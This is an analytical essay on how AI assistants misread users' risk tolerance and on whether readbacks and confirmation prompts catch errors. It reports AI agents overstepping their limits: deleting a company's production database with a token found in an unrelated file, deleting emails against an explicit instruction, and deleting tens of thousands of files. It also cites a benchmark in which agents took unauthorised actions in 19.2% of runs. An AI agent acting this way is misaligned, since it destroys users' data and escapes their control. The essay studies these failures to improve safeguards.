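A search of papers published up to early December 2026 found no experiment that counted how often real users corrected an assistant's restatement of their risk tolerance. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used real people's answers but scripted their replies to the assistant.

People don't answer questions about risk consistently. In a US survey question with four possible answers, 41% of households chose a different one when the same person answered again two years later. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, but in a European study with no crisis, about a third of people still moved by two or more points on a 0–10 scale within six months.

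Bakshi and colleagues gave seven AI models the profiles of 800 of the US households and asked what share of its money each household should put in stocks. They ran each profile once with the person's first answer and once with the second, and kept everything else the same. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. On a $10,000 investment, that is a difference of $2,400 to $3,500 in stocks. Sending the same profile twice moved the recommended share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

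The models relied heavily on one unreliable answer. *One Size Fits None* (2026) similarly reports that models based portfolios mainly on a client's stated risk tolerance and largely ignored the client's capacity for loss.

Warning the models that the answer was noisy made some of them more consistent but introduced a new error. They moved cautious clients towards a standard middle portfolio, so people who had said they would take no risk got 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Asking a clarifying question worked far better. When the scripted client corrected the answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still adjusted their advice when the client confirmed that their view had really changed.

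So the models can use a correction well. The test didn't measure whether a person would make one, because the script always supplied it. If only 35% of clients corrected a wrong answer and the rest confirmed it, the average swing would be about 22 points (0.35 × 1.9 + 0.65 × 33.5).

### An experiment with planted misreadings

To measure that missing rate, researchers would need to know each person's limit before the assistant mentions a figure. They could give each participant $50 to invest in a simulated fund, let them keep what remained, and ask what loss they would accept in the worst 5 years out of 100. A week later, the assistant would read back its interpretation. Half of the participants would see a correct readback and half a planted misreading, in one of three wordings. For someone whose limit was $2.50, these might be:

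| Wording | Correct readback | Planted misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "I'll choose a cautious fund." | "I'll choose a balanced fund." |
| Percentage | "There's a 5 in 100 chance of losing more than 5%." | "There's a 5 in 100 chance of losing more than 14%." |
| Consequence | "There's a 5 in 100 chance that you'd be down more than $2.50." | "There's a 5 in 100 chance that you'd be down more than $7." |

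The percentage and consequence versions contain the same information, so any difference in results would come from the use of dollar amounts. If a wording made 40% of people object whether the readback was correct or wrong, their objections would not indicate whether the assistant had misread them.

Some participants should see a misreading that is too cautious, since they might be less likely to object to a loss smaller than they would accept. Another group should see no readback and state their limit again after a week. Otherwise the researchers would count people who had changed their minds as having missed an error.

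If the true detection rates were 35% for one wording and 50% for another, researchers would need to show a wrong readback to about 170 people per wording to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Testing three wordings, with as many people seeing correct readbacks as wrong ones, would take about 1,020 people, plus the two extra groups. Each person should see only one readback, because seeing several wrong ones would teach them to expect errors.

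The results would be inputs to the cost rule. Suppose the dollar wording raised detection from 35% to 50% but raised false alarms from 5% to 10%. With $2,000 at stake and a 10% chance of a misreading, the extra detection would save the user about $30 on average, and the extra false alarms would cost them 9 cents.

The same design would work for files. Participants could bring their own folder, say which files they would mind losing, and later read one of three messages: "I'll remove clutter", "I'll delete 12% of this folder", or a sentence that names the files to be deleted. The researchers would work on a copy, so nobody would lose anything.

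A second round could show each participant 20 correct readbacks before a wrong one, to test whether people check a reliable assistant less carefully. If far fewer participants caught the error, an assistant should save its readbacks for the most important decisions.

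## What reports from deployed agents show

Most evidence from real use comes from incident reports, in which people describe what an agent did to their files or data. A good report shows step by step how a failure happened, but not how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong and few people report minor losses, such as a few old screenshots. Many reports also give only one party's account.

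The agent's own explanation calls for particular caution. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model writes a plausible answer that may not describe what led to the action.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depend on. Founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

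To do this, the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give it commands. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups seemed to be deleted with it, all in nine seconds.

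When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. It also admitted to breaking its rules, and quoted one against running destructive commands in git, software that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. The rule was clearly meant to prevent actions like deleting a storage volume, though its wording covered only git commands.

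The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery in an April 27 post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Someone who read only Crane's first account would think that three months of bookings were gone.

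Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that Railway kept the backups in the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Crane wrote that every token had full access, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that the agent sent the deletion request and that Railway's API carried it out immediately.

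### What a readback would have said

Suppose the agent had stopped to read back its plan. Working from its guess, it might have written:

> I'd fix the credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume in staging. This wouldn't affect production.

Crane could easily have approved this. If he didn't mind losing test data, the agent would have understood his risk tolerance correctly. Its prediction was wrong, and users can catch that kind of mistake only if they know something about the system that the agent doesn't.

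Asking might still have helped. A user who had assigned a routine task might have wondered why it required deleting anything. If the readback had mentioned the token, Crane would have learned that a token for managing domains could delete his data. But in both cases, the user would have to look closely at a message that described the action as harmless.

Checking the prediction first would have changed the message itself. The agent could have looked up what the volume contained and read the documentation. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells another customer, who had deleted a volume on April 13, that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. The employee points out that the API documentation already said so. With those facts, the readback might have been:

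> I'd delete volume 3d2c42fb, which holds your production database. According to Railway's documentation, this is permanent and also deletes the volume's backups. The newest separate copy I can find is three months old.

It's hard to imagine anyone saying yes to that. An agent that knew these facts probably wouldn't have suggested the deletion, so much of the benefit would have come from learning them, before it asked the user anything. The case supports both checking and asking, but the agent has to check first so that it has something reliable to ask about. Since agents often failed to predict delayed harm in tests, the check should rely on a lookup where possible, not on the model's judgment.

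The second readback would also have contained an error, because Railway eventually recovered the data. But wrongly calling a deletion permanent does much less damage than wrongly calling it harmless, and an agent shouldn't count on a recovery that the documentation doesn't promise.

Railway has since made API deletions reversible for 48 hours, as website deletions already were. This works well for a production database because people notice quickly when one disappears. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. Two days would be far too short for the 40 old files on the crowded drive.

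Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by email or text message. If Railway's API had only returned an "Are you sure?" prompt, the agent could have answered yes.

### An inbox, a test folder and some old branches

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but the agent started deleting emails from her real one.

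The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post, in which she says she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. In her screenshots, the agent plans to bin everything older than February 15 that isn't on its list of emails to keep.

Yue had in effect asked for a consequence readback, a list of what the agent would remove, and the agent skipped it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the agent ran out of room for its record of the session, compressed the record, and lost her instruction. The agent later told Yue that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against the explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction.

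Unlike better wording, software that held every deletion until Yue pressed a button would have saved these emails, because it wouldn't have depended on what the model retained.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of a developer's working files in 103 seconds. The story relies on one person's account, in a Reddit post that is no longer online.

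TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer had told an AI agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the agent's 11 repair jobs went smoothly. In the last one, it cleared out an old test copy containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to somewhere else on the computer, in this case the live files. The agent followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted about 7,300.

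Here the agent apparently understood the instruction and tried to follow it. Its readback would probably have promised to clear out the test copy and leave the working files alone. That was what the developer wanted, but the promise would have been false. A trial run that counted the files might have exposed the problem, because 55,550 is more than seven times the expected number, but only if it followed the junctions exactly as the real deletion did. A count that skipped them would have returned about 7,300 and made the false promise look well supported.

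OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described a similar mistake in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), which concerned "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in Codex, the company's coding tool. Most often, the model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting for the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. The users had typically given it full access and turned off the protections that would have confined it.

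Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a clearer example of a misreading, drawn from the company's internal incident log. A user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a code project. The agent finds branches on the remote server and tries to delete them, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. This is the same problem as "clean this up" on the crowded drive. In another example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, which might belong to somebody else. Anthropic adapted these examples to show what its safety software should block, so the original incidents may have been messier.

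| Case | What went wrong | Would a readback have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Wrong prediction, and a rule ignored in spirit | Probably, if the agent had looked up the volume first |
| Yue's inbox | Lost instruction | No, because she had already asked for one |
| 48,218 working files | Wrong prediction | Possibly, with a file count from a realistic trial run |
| Home folders in Codex | Mistake in carrying out the plan | Probably not, because the plan itself was harmless |
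| Old branches | Misread scope | Yes, if it had said the branches were on the server |

Only the last case is mainly a misreading, but misreadings may be underreported because they can be harder to notice. When an agent deletes a database, the owner can see that it's gone and knows the agent deleted it. An investor whose fund falls by $1,400 may blame the market and never find out that the assistant misjudged how much they were willing to lose.

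### Overstepping in 19.2% of test runs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned incidents like these into a test in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 public cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorised. For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the user's authorisation. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there from the user's account.

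They simulated each case, then varied the setting, the pressure on the agent or the harm at stake, for a total of 286 tasks. The agent could always finish without overstepping, but nothing prevented it from overstepping. It could also contact a simulated user, who agreed to proposals within the instruction and refused the others.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2% included an unauthorised action. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. A language model scored the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it about unauthorised actions in 97.

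The paper overstates its findings when it concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. The researchers built every task around a situation in which some agent had already overstepped, and they acknowledge in the appendix that public cases may reflect which failures people choose to share rather than what deployed agents usually do. The rate for everyday errands is probably lower, but it could be higher for long projects, since each run had a five-minute limit.

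Agents took unauthorised actions almost as often when those actions would do direct harm. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs with such harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Like Liu and colleagues' result, this supports fixed rules about when to ask.

The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs in which it completed its task, so a user who checks only the result could miss these actions.

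Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of task. But the difference doesn't prove that consulting the user prevented overstepping, because agents may ask more often when the limit is easy to see.

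The simulated user was also designed to refuse every unauthorised proposal, whereas real users would let some through. Even so, agents that asked overstepped in 14% of runs, so they must often have asked about something else or ignored the answer.

### What happens when the prompts keep coming

Claude Code used to ask for permission before many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts, while an earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine, so neither figure is evidence that users were careless.

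To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop fits the idea that people stop reading prompts once they get used to them. Some of it may instead arise because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer with real code to lose might read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

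If users caught only 13.6% of wrong readbacks, the break-even loss in the cost rule would rise from $33 to about $82. But the testers saw computer commands, and it can be hard to tell that a short command would do serious damage. People might catch more errors if they read a consequence instead, such as "This would delete all 300 files in your project." Anthropic changed only the text of one prompt, so researchers could repeat the experiment with a consequence in place of the command and compare the two detection rates.

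Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. For most of them, the rule was broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Prompting users about harmless commands can therefore lead them to turn off the warnings about dangerous ones too.

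However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and describe the work before it starts, when it is still easy to change. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. But the difference does show that users of the same product can reject requests at very different rates depending on what they are approving.

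A consequence readback should therefore look more like a plan than a permission prompt. If the assistant cleaning the drive asked about each of the 300 files in turn, the user might stop reading long before it reached the thesis drafts.

### What developers prescribe

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", but it doesn't set a threshold for when to ask.

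The October 2026 version comes closer to a readback. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the user these assumptions and allows corrections.

Asking the model to state its assumption may not show the user what follows from it. A user can easily agree with "You prefer predictable hours" without knowing what that preference would cost them. The model can show the cost by saying, "I've ranked the hospital job first because its hours are predictable, although it pays $6,000 less."

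The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also includes a principle called "Control and communicate side effects". The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI moved this principle from the root level of its rules to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. The model should also check with users who might not stand by their request if they thought it over. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully follow the document.

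Amazon's guidance for designers is more specific. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025) says that before an AI tool acts, it should present the proposed changes, their potential effects, the affected resources, and whether the user can reverse the change. Simple approval is enough for low-risk changes. The guidance reserves additional confirmation for serious or irreversible ones, which should help keep users' attention.

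In one of its own examples, a user asks to delete a storage bucket. The assistant replies that it will first delete the objects inside, "if any", and then the bucket, and asks whether to proceed. The user doesn't learn the important part, which is whether the bucket is empty or holds ten years of invoices. The example covers only the start of the process, and the guidance calls for a fuller statement before the deletion. Still, the assistant could have looked inside the bucket before asking.

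Anthropic has moved towards having its agents ask users fewer questions. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, an automated check blocks actions that seem irreversible or destructive, and the agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

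| Developer's rules | Ask for confirmation? | Ask for a statement of effects? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Yes, when the user's intent is unclear or they might not endorse the request on reflection | Yes, in general terms |
| Amazon's Cloudscape guidance | Yes, with an extra step for serious or irreversible actions | Yes, including the affected resources and reversibility |
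| Anthropic's auto mode | Only as a fallback, after the automated check blocks an action | No |

A readback could satisfy even Amazon's list and still be false because the agent is mistaken. The PocketOS agent could have named the volume, described the effect as "staging only" and asked for extra confirmation. Anthropic's automated check addresses one version of this problem. Before a git command that could discard unsaved work, the check receives the current state of the project, which shows what the command would erase. A similar lookup could show which live services depend on a storage volume before an agent asks to delete it.
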